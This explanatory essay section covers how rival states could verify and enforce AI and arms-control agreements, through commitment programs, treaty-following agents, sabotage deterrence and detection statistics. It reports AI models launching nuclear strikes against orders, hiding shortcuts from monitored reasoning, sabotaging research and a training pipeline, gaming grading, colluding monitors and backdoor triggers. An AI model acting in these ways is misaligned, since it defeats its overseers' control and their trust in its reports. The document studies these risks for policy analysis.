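The panel that reviewed the lattice results recommends combining methods based on different kinds of mathematics and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a method that fails. In a treaty, each side could choose one method and the system could require both, which would protect both sides unless one of them could break both methods. Power meters, interviews and whistleblowers would still provide some evidence if the cryptography failed completely.

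The panel also urges AI companies to share what they find, including which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. Rival governments could test a proposed verification system together and share the same kind of information. The results would be most convincing between countries with similarly capable AI, since each could expect to find most of what the other had found. A country far behind couldn't tell what the leader had left out.

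## Commitments carried out by AI systems

Detecting a broken promise does little to help a country that is by then too weak to respond. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, A attacks because B will soon be strong enough to take back anything it offers. Suppose B promised A 0.55 of the stake in every period. A would get 5.5 in total, compared with 5 from war, and B would get 4.5, compared with 3. Both would prefer this deal to war now, but from the next period on, B could do better by fighting than by keeping the promise.

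Verification makes a breach visible. B could also give itself a reason not to cheat, for example by handing over something valuable that it would lose if it did. Or it could try to make a breach impossible by giving control to a machine that would carry out the deal whatever B later wanted. AI systems might be able to carry out far more complicated promises than earlier machines could, and a rival might be able to inspect them, which it can't do with a president's mind.

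### Programs that read each other's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a deal that fails for lack of trust. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2.

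| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Both get 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | Both get 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get a payoff of 1 when they could have had 2. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

Suppose each player submits a computer program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium,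 though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to papers from 1984 and 1988.

The idea would also remove the advantage of a surprise attack. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 fails because a surprise attack would get A 0.7 or B 0.5. Suppose programs controlled both countries' forces, and each would attack if the other's code was different from its own. A could no longer catch B off guard. A war would then be worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would prefer the split.

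Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would defect over even a stray comment in the code, and rival governments are unlikely to write identical software. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this problem with programs that cooperate if they find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects against them.

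Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program of this kind, which cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other if they may search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate. Their code guarantees that if a short enough proof that both will cooperate exists, both will. The logician Martin Löb proved, roughly, that anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so the copies can find the proof they need.

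Real governments would know only part of how a rival's system works. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this by giving each program a set of probabilities about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. But transparency does not guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The researchers were worried about too much cooperation, because developers often use one AI system to check another, and systems that understand each other well might collude against the people relying on them. Governments that used AI to inspect each other's AI would face the same risk.

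### Revealing a secret only to a committed rival

Programs that carry out commitments work when both sides know how strong the other is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines what such programs could do about private information. In its main example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

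Suppose each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and B wins a war with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong, and makes a single offer. A strong B will accept no less than 0.7, and a weak B will accept 0.3. Offering 0.7 leaves A with 0.3. Offering 0.3 gives A 0.58 on average, even though a strong B will refuse and fight, so A makes the low offer.

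If B is in fact strong, both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 0.75. A would get 0.25, compared with 0.1 from war, and B would gain 0.05. But B can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, and it could easily lose more than 0.05 if A then attacked the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a commitment device that determines both how that side acts and what it reveals. B's device opens the country to inspection only if A's device binds A to accept the agreed division and not exploit the weak point. Otherwise, B keeps its secret and punishes A as severely as it can.

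They prove that with such devices, any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least as much as it could get while the other was punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which neither side could do better without making the other worse off. An avoidable war is never efficient, so some peaceful deal is always available.

The proof assumes that each side can verify what the other reveals, that each can read the other's device, and that neither can override its own. Both sides must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is. The simplest devices cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed programs that simulate each other. These programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, because otherwise each would simulate the other forever. A cheater can exploit this, but if the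 programs cooperate unconditionally 1 percent of the time, the cheater gains at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this to work. A government would have to show that the published code really controlled its forces, and the code itself might contain secrets. One solution they suggest is for each AI system to put a copy of itself in a sealed computer, where the copies could read each other completely but report only permitted information. The computer would delete everything if a copy tried to send out more. As with other verification hardware, both governments would have to trust that computer.

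### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes using ordinary AI agents as a commitment device. Governments may come to use such agents for much of their work, including logistics, intelligence and cyberattacks. A treaty-following agent would obey its government but refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. For example, two countries might agree that their agents will not attack each other's critical infrastructure.

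The proposal is meant to help with agreements that would otherwise require very intrusive monitoring, and with promises to share the future benefits of AI. Delaney thought rivals would have no reason to believe such a promise from a country with a decisive strategic advantage. If that country's economy and armed forces ran on treaty-following agents, its leaders would find it harder to break the promise.

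AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the laws of war. A treaty is harder to follow than a list of principles because its parties often disagree about what it means. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that AI agents could apply the usual international rules for interpreting treaties, or that the parties could set up a special tribunal. Each government would still have to check that its rival had not trained its agents to interpret every unclear phrase in the rival's favor.

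Treaty-following AI has been proposed as a "verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism", if it proves technically and legally feasible. But an agent's refusal to violate a treaty does not restrain anyone else. A general whose AI refuses to plan an attack can ask human officers to plan it instead. The commitment would therefore constrain a country most if it could no longer fight without its AI systems.

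### Trusting systems that nobody fully understands

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would have an elegant design that other AI systems could check. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that machine learning has instead produced large and messy systems. Attempts to understand even the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, have mostly failed. Leskelä compares several ways AI systems might still make credible commitments.

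| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Rivals inspect how each other's systems make decisions | Complex systems may stay opaque, and a system could prepare to cheat before the inspection |
| Arbitrator | A much more capable system judges whether a promise is sincere | It could cost more than the deals are worth |
| Networks of trust | Two systems that do not understand each other rely on a third that understands both | The right links may not exist |
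| Automatic device | A simple machine responds to a fixed trigger | It cannot handle complicated deals or unexpected events |
| Delegation | A country sends an agent whose own goals give it a reason to keep the deal | The rival has to verify those goals |
| Reputation | Cheats lose future partners | It fails when one breach could eliminate all rivals |

Rivals could begin by inspecting each other's model weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Inspectors with a full copy could run as many tests as they liked, but they would also have their rival's model. They could instead run the tests in a closed facility. However, even complete access to the weights does not yet let anyone predict everything a model will do.

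Two governments might find it easier to trust a system they had trained together, with both watching what went into it. Leskelä thinks that if several equally capable parties built an arbitrator, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. A country with less advanced AI than its partner would have more reason to worry, because the partner might have trained the system to behave normally until it received a secret signal.

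The two governments could then take joint custody of the finished system by encrypting its weights so that running or changing them required a key from each side. This would stop either government from secretly retraining the system, but either could shut it down by withholding its key. A shared system might be most useful for tasks that both sides wanted done, such as judging whether someone had broken a treaty. If it also controlled weapons, it could end up ruling both countries.

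### Restraining a country with overwhelming power

Patell and Guest consider what would make a promise of restraint believable if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage. They call the two obstacles described earlier the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The power shift problem is that penalties lose their force as the country grows stronger. The type shift problem is that its leaders or their aims may change, and the aims could change simply because domination is within reach.

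The model shows why making a sacrifice to signal goodwill would not be convincing. Suppose that dominating the world is worth 100 to an aggressive country and nothing extra to a restrained one, and that either would lose 10 in a preventive war. A restrained country would give up as much as 10 to prevent that war. An aggressive country would give up as much as 110, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. It would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained country was willing to make to prove its good intentions.

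A penalty that applies only if the country breaks its promise can work, but it has to be at least 100. Aggressive and restrained countries would then both keep the promise, so a rival would not need to know which kind it was facing. If new leaders might value domination more highly, the penalty would have to be large enough to deter them too.

Damage to its reputation is unlikely to deter a country from breaking a commitment. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other countries could do little to the United States if it no longer needed them. Patell and Guest suggest adding legal obstacles, such as a duty to consult Congress before a first strike. Congress would have to word the law carefully. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might not include a quick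 attack by AI-controlled weapons.

They also examine three more drastic mechanisms, which they consider speculative and far outside current policy.

With an escrow mechanism, the United States would hand over assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were money, it could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest think AI chips would work better, because the United States could leave them in another country indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But in the example above, chips worth 60 would not deter a country that valued domination at 100. A deposit that seems huge today might also look small after an AI-driven economic boom. The United States might even retake the chips by force, though it would have to attack its rival at the same moment.

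Active shields, an idea Drexler described in 1987, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Some would fire only after the other side had attacked. Rivals would have to be sure that the limits worked, nobody could remove them, and the owner had few weapons without them. The owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favor trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

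A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine where it is. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile could not be used to retaliate either, so a country that relied on its missiles for deterrence could not limit all of them this way.

Automatic degradation would damage or lock a country's own assets if the country attacked first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A fully automatic system that left no time for a vote would be harder for a powerful country to block, but a false alarm could cripple a country that had done nothing wrong, and a rival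 would have a reason to cause one.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring rivals who were sure of the worst might require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. If rivals had the doubts described earlier, several weak measures together might be enough. The promise also might not need to be permanent, because rivals may expect to catch up.

### Whether anyone can verify what an AI system will do

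Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict. Inspectors checking a missile do not face this problem, because a missile does not make decisions. The article describes an experiment in which researchers tested twelve AI models, including Claude-3.5 and o3-mini, as national decision-makers. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning still did so. AI has advanced a great deal since those models, but the experiment shows that telling a system to obey a rule does not guarantee that it will.

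Inspectors might learn more from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. But training can make that reasoning less informative, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

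According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small experiment, not the training of a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

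A government could use the same effect to deceive inspectors by training a system until its reasoning no longer mentioned treaty violations. An honest government might do this by mistake. If it penalized its agents for even considering a violation, they could end up breaking the treaty without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Other evidence from 2026 also suggests caution. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Researchers at Anthropic found cases in which AI models secretly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a training pipeline. But Dragan and Popa report that the newer Gemini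 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

If a system passes 10,000 independent tests like these, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that it would fail fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar ones. But the situation rivals fear most is a real opportunity to dominate the world, and nobody can be sure that a test resembles it closely enough. A system might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

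A commitment does not have to be certain to prevent a war. In the example at the start of this section, A gets 5.5 if B's commitment holds and 3.25 if it fails after one period. War is worth 5 to A, so A prefers the deal if it thinks the commitment is at least 78 percent likely to hold. If failure would leave A with nothing from then on, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Current methods may not justify either level of confidence in an AI system that its owner has a strong incentive to disguise.

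### Retraining, replacing or bypassing the system

Even if inspectors showed that a particular model would keep a treaty, its owner could later retrain it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests. Attestation could show that the model in use was still the one inspectors had tested, provided both sides trusted the hardware.

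The owner could also leave the approved model unaltered and use a different one. To rule this out, inspectors would have to find any secret data center able to run a powerful model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Relying on an AI system's commitment therefore still requires monitoring chips and buildings, and may require more monitoring.

A government might get around the treaty even while using the approved model. It could give the model false reports that its rival had attacked first, or divide a forbidden plan into tasks that each looked harmless. It could also ask for scientific research and use the results to build weapons without the model's help. A model that refused all research with possible military uses would be safer for rivals, but its owner would lose many of its benefits.

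AI systems already help develop new ones, so a government could use a treaty-following system to build a successor that ignored the treaty. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to help with a successor unless the successor had the same restriction. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the same technique could also make a harmful goal permanent. Developers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a commitment is more believable if the system's owner cannot change it.

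### Threats become more believable too

A machine that can commit a country to peace can also commit it to attack unless it gets what it wants. In the original bargaining example, any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war. Suppose A installs a program that will attack unless A receives 0.69. If B learns of this before making its own commitment, its best response is to accept 0.31, because war is worth only 0.3 to it. If B commits first, it can demand 0.49 and leave A with 0.51. If both install such programs before seeing the other's, their demands add up to 1.18, which exceeds the total of 1, and the programs start a war that neither side wanted.

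Each country therefore has a reason to commit before its rival does, which could make a crisis more dangerous. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing on a fair division before installing any systems. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that several divisions may seem fair, so the developers of different systems would have to coordinate on one or make their systems flexible enough to accept others.

Leskelä thinks committing to cooperation may be easier than committing to a threat. Proving that a complex AI system will do something usually takes work by both sides, and a country has little reason to help verify a threat against itself. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because the target can understand them without much help. They are also better suited to destruction than to carrying out complicated agreements. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a retaliatory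 nuclear strike with little human involvement, but it told almost no one, which limited the system's value as a deterrent.

Better monitoring could remove some of this protection, since a country that watches everything its rival builds can't easily avoid noticing a threat. Patell and Guest add that if a country can make binding promises, its rivals might find it easier to extract them. A country that could prove it would respect its neighbors' independence could also face pressure to bind itself to much less reasonable demands.

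## What follows detection and how much certainty is enough

Catching a rival breaking a treaty does not necessarily make a country safer. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", when negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government thinking of cheating will consider how the other side would respond, as well as whether it would be caught. If it expects only protests and a long dispute over the evidence, even certain detection will not deter it.

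Countries may detect a treaty violation and still not punish it. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles banned. Nobody needed inspectors to detect these violations. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's.

In the earlier inspection example, B gains 3 by cheating unseen and loses 2 if A catches it, so a 60 percent chance of detection is enough to deter B. That assumes A's response always works. Suppose instead that the response works with probability *r*, and that B keeps its gain of 3 whenever the response fails. If A detects cheating with probability *p*, B expects 3 − 5*pr* from cheating, so *pr* has to be at least 0.6 to deter it. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the response has to work at least two times in three.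 If the response works only half the time, B would not be deterred even if A were certain to detect cheating.

### The time available

A response can fail because it comes too late. Verification protects a country only if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>respond</sub> < *T*<sub>breakout</sub>,

where the terms on the left are the times needed to detect the violation, decide what to do and make the response take effect, and *T*<sub>breakout</sub> is the breakout time. All the clocks start when the cheating does.

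Suppose A needs three months to detect a violation by B, two to decide what to do and four to respond, for a total of nine months. If B needs 12 months to gain a decisive capability, A has three months to spare. If B needs only six, A's response takes effect three months after B has gained the capability. Better inspectors could not solve this, because even if they caught B on the first day, deciding and responding would still take A all six months.

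A could save time by deciding in advance what it will do, or the treaty could make breakout slower. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran chose the second approach. American officials estimated that before the agreement Iran could have made enough uranium for a bomb in two or three months, and that the agreement's limits on its equipment raised this to about a year.

Detection times also vary, so an average can be misleading. Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding a violation in any given month. They are almost certain to find it eventually, but if breakout takes 12 months and the decision and response take six, they have to find it in the first six months. Their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 88 percent. If breakout takes eight months, they have only two months, and their chance falls to 51 percent.

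A data center the size of Horinger could break an AI training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations within hours, before any government could meet to discuss it. Breaking a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would take about five months, so a nine-month process would be too slow, but one month to detect, one to decide and two to respond would be fast enough. A country would need more time to turn a finished model into military power, but responding then would be harder because the owner could have copied the model to many places. Daley writes that detection at that stage provides "information, not a warning", so he wants chips to report on a training run while it is still under way.

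### Whether the response would survive

When attacking is easy, B can attack whatever A plans to respond with. If A plans to restart its own AI program, B might hack A's data centers before the program catches up. If A plans to destroy B's data centers, B might disable A's missiles or the networks that guide them. The weeks between detection and response could be especially dangerous, because B would know a response was coming and might gain by striking first.

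The response must therefore both arrive in time and survive B's attempts to stop it to count toward the required success rate of two in three. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of arriving in time and an 80 percent chance of surviving. If these chances are independent, it works 64 percent of the time, slightly less than A needs when it detects 90 percent of violations.

Transparency can only partly replace defense. A country can leave its cities open to attack, as every nuclear power does, but it needs to protect the forces it would use to respond to a violation. Missile submarines meet this requirement for now. But a threat to start a nuclear war over an AI training run may be hard to believe, so a country might also need milder responses that are well protected.

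### Matching the violator or cutting it off

The mildest military response to a violation is to do what the violator has done. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of its own within the month. By then the two countries had argued for five years, during which Russia had deployed its missile.

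Matching works if the violator's head start is not decisive. If A takes three months to notice B's violation and two more to decide to match it, B has a five-month lead. The country with more computing power could make up the time. A training run that took five months at Horinger would take about 11 days at the largest American data center, so the United States could start months later and still finish first. China could not do the same if the United States cheated, so it might want a larger margin of safety in any treaty.

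A country that keeps idle chips and trained staff so that it can match a violation also shortens its own breakout time, which may alarm its rival. And if the treaty was meant to stop anyone from building a system that people could not control, a second violation would add to the danger.

Sanctions carry less risk of war, and a government can lift them if the accusation proves false. But they take months or years to hurt, and they would do little to a country that was about to become powerful enough to ignore them. They also work only if the government imposing them still has something to withhold. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license was the second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,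 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to cut off those sales would deter little. Daley suggests graduated penalties that begin with closer inspection and go on to the loss of market access, which both sides would still value.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage could work faster than sanctions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, because they would be in danger whether the country kept control of the system or lost it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack.

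They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic actions:

- Spies read the messages of a rival's AI developers.
- Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply.
- Missiles hit the data center or its power plant. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this will probably be unnecessary.
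- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM would use offense's advantage over defense to enforce restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. They want governments to keep data centers vulnerable by agreeing not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

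The plan still needs verification. A government that feared sabotage would have a reason to admit inspectors, who could tell its rivals which data centers served only ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project broke the rules. They scorn treaties that nobody can verify or enforce.

Critics doubt that governments could see enough to make MAIM work. The AI Frontiers article on superintelligence deterrence makes this objection, and the evidence on hidden data centers mostly supports it. Satellites can easily find undeclared sites only when the sites are large, although Hendrycks and colleagues make the claim without this limit. Satellites also cannot show that researchers have just discovered a much better algorithm.

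The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a country must attack a rival that has not yet attacked anyone, because of what the rival's project may become. No obvious event marks the moment to act. A saboteur could also easily go too far if, as Mueller expects, even the victim does not know its own threshold for nuclear retaliation.

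Secret sabotage has further problems. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps hide sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, but an attack that nobody notices does not warn the victim to stop, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a software bug. The damage is also usually temporary. The computer worm Stuxnet, which they offer as a model, wrecked about a thousand machines in Iran's uranium program, but Iran replaced them. Sabotage may be most useful for lengthening breakout time while governments negotiate, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

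### Adequate verification

No monitoring system finds every violation, so governments have to decide which ones they can tolerate missing. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification of the INF Treaty had to let the United States detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Verification can be adequate by this standard even if it misses small violations.

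Under this definition, adequacy depends on the weapon as much as on the sensors. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a missile defense treaty prohibited one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. The six-year dispute did the United States little harm because the radar never went into operation, but that would be far too long to settle a dispute over a banned AI system that could be ready in five months.

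The standard also leaves open how sure a government must be before it responds. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B is cheating. A's monitoring system raises an alarm 90 percent of the time if a country is cheating, and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Among 1,000 countries in B's position, 50 would be cheating and 45 of them would set off the alarm, as would 95 of the 950 honest ones. An alarm therefore means cheating in only 45 cases out of 140, or about 32 percent.

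If engineers cut the rate of false alarms to 1 percent, only 9.5 in every 1,000 countries would set off a false alarm, and an alarm would mean cheating about 83 percent of the time. Catching more cheaters would help much less. If the system caught every cheater but still gave false alarms 10 percent of the time, an alarm would mean cheating only 34 percent of the time.

The original system is much better at reassuring A. If there is no alarm, the chance that B is cheating falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. But if an honest country faced the same 10 percent risk of a false alarm every month, it would have a 72 percent chance of setting off at least one in a year.

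How A should react depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose A loses 6 if it fails to stop a cheater and 4 if it sabotages an honest country. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 4/(4 + 6), or 40 percent, so A should not sabotage on the first system's alarm but should on the better system's. If A loses only 0.5 by wrongly demanding an extra inspection, and the inspection would stop a cheater in time, A should demand one whenever the chance of cheating is above about 8 percent. Even the first system's alarm is enough for that, which is a good reason to begin with mild responses.

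A second check could also reduce the doubt. If an inspection with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise from 32 to 81 percent. But this assumes the two checks are independent. Two teams that relied on the same faulty power meter would make the same mistake, and a rival might deliberately cause false alarms. If the second check takes two months and A has only one to spare, A has to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

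Two officials can reasonably disagree about the same alarm if they began with different levels of suspicion. An official who initially saw a 5 percent chance that B was cheating would still think B is probably innocent, while one who started at 30 percent would now put the chance at 79 percent. Engineers can measure how often the system makes mistakes, but they cannot tell either official how suspicious to be before the alarm.

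### Three inspections or seven

A disagreement of this kind obstructed a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union feared they would also spy.

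Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 20 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors picked sites at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If five were tests, three inspections would have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 92 percent chance. Three inspections might therefore be enough if developing an important new weapon required a series of tests, but even seven would be too few if it required only one.

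Daley stresses that each government's number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept and did not come from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors.

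Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinions but does not determine what counts as adequate verification. In the test ban debates, for example, both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from them. Opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but they assumed that a cheater would find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion, and they argued that any chance of success made the ban unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult all this would be and the consequences of getting caught.

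He expects the same argument over AI, and thinks it would worsen the vicious circle between fear of leaks and doubt about compliance. When a government restricts what inspectors can see, opponents of the treaty in the rival country can use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle. In the earlier example, where a deal needed openness between 0.6 and 0.8, legislators who insisted on 0.9 would block a deal that would have worked.

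In Daley's test case, the United States and China would each announce any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. He considers this a weaker bargain than a limit on what AI can do. Even so, it would raise disputes about how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to count a run spread over several sites. Some objections would expose real flaws, while others would be attempts to block the agreement. He admits that the plan is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent, since a leader who expected that would not want to give warning.

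To slow the loop, he wants the two countries to test verification methods together before their positions harden. They would agree beforehand what kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat the tests and publish the remaining uncertainty. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, though AI would need much shorter cycles.

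In the INF talks, American officials settled for narrower inspections after realizing what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States. This suggests that governments can lower their own demands for verification. Legislators who ask for perfect verification may likewise change their minds when they learn that the same verification would apply to their own country's laboratories.

### What governments have agreed

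Verification between the largest nuclear powers has been getting weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In its report on 2024, the US State Department judged that Russia might at times have gone slightly over the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but had not exceeded it on a large scale. A small excess might not matter by Nitze's standard, but without inspectors the Americans could no longer be sure it was small.

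The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to any inspections. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a Washington summit later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue in November, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

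Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Iklé's question still had no public answer two months later, when EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

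The channel could still help countries decide more quickly whether an alarm is false. If one country's AI system escaped its owners' control and attacked foreign networks, that country would have a reason to say so quickly to prevent a war. But a country that was cheating could use the channel to lie, and its rival would need independent evidence, which the channel does not provide, to know whether the claim was true.

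In a speech on the 10th, Bessent raised expectations for November by saying that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, as ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent announced their agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This pledge seems to go further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

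The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. The official summary in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention a pledge about military decisions. Neither this summary nor Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne describe an exchange of testing methods, a joint text or a way to check compliance. According to a headline above Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

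Bessent spoke at one point of human involvement in "any military decisions" and at another of major operations, and a person could be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving a whole campaign in advance. Compliance with even a detailed rule would be very hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that does not. Secure hardware could show that someone had pressed a button, but not whether that person had time to think. A government might also remove the human step with a single software update, so the breakout time could be minutes.

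Exchanging testing methods would be a more promising start. Each country could run the other's tests on its own models and learn how often they gave false alarms, without giving foreign inspectors access to its secrets. But it would learn nothing about the other country's models until that country agreed to let someone test them.

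## How rival states could deceive AI-run intelligence and verification

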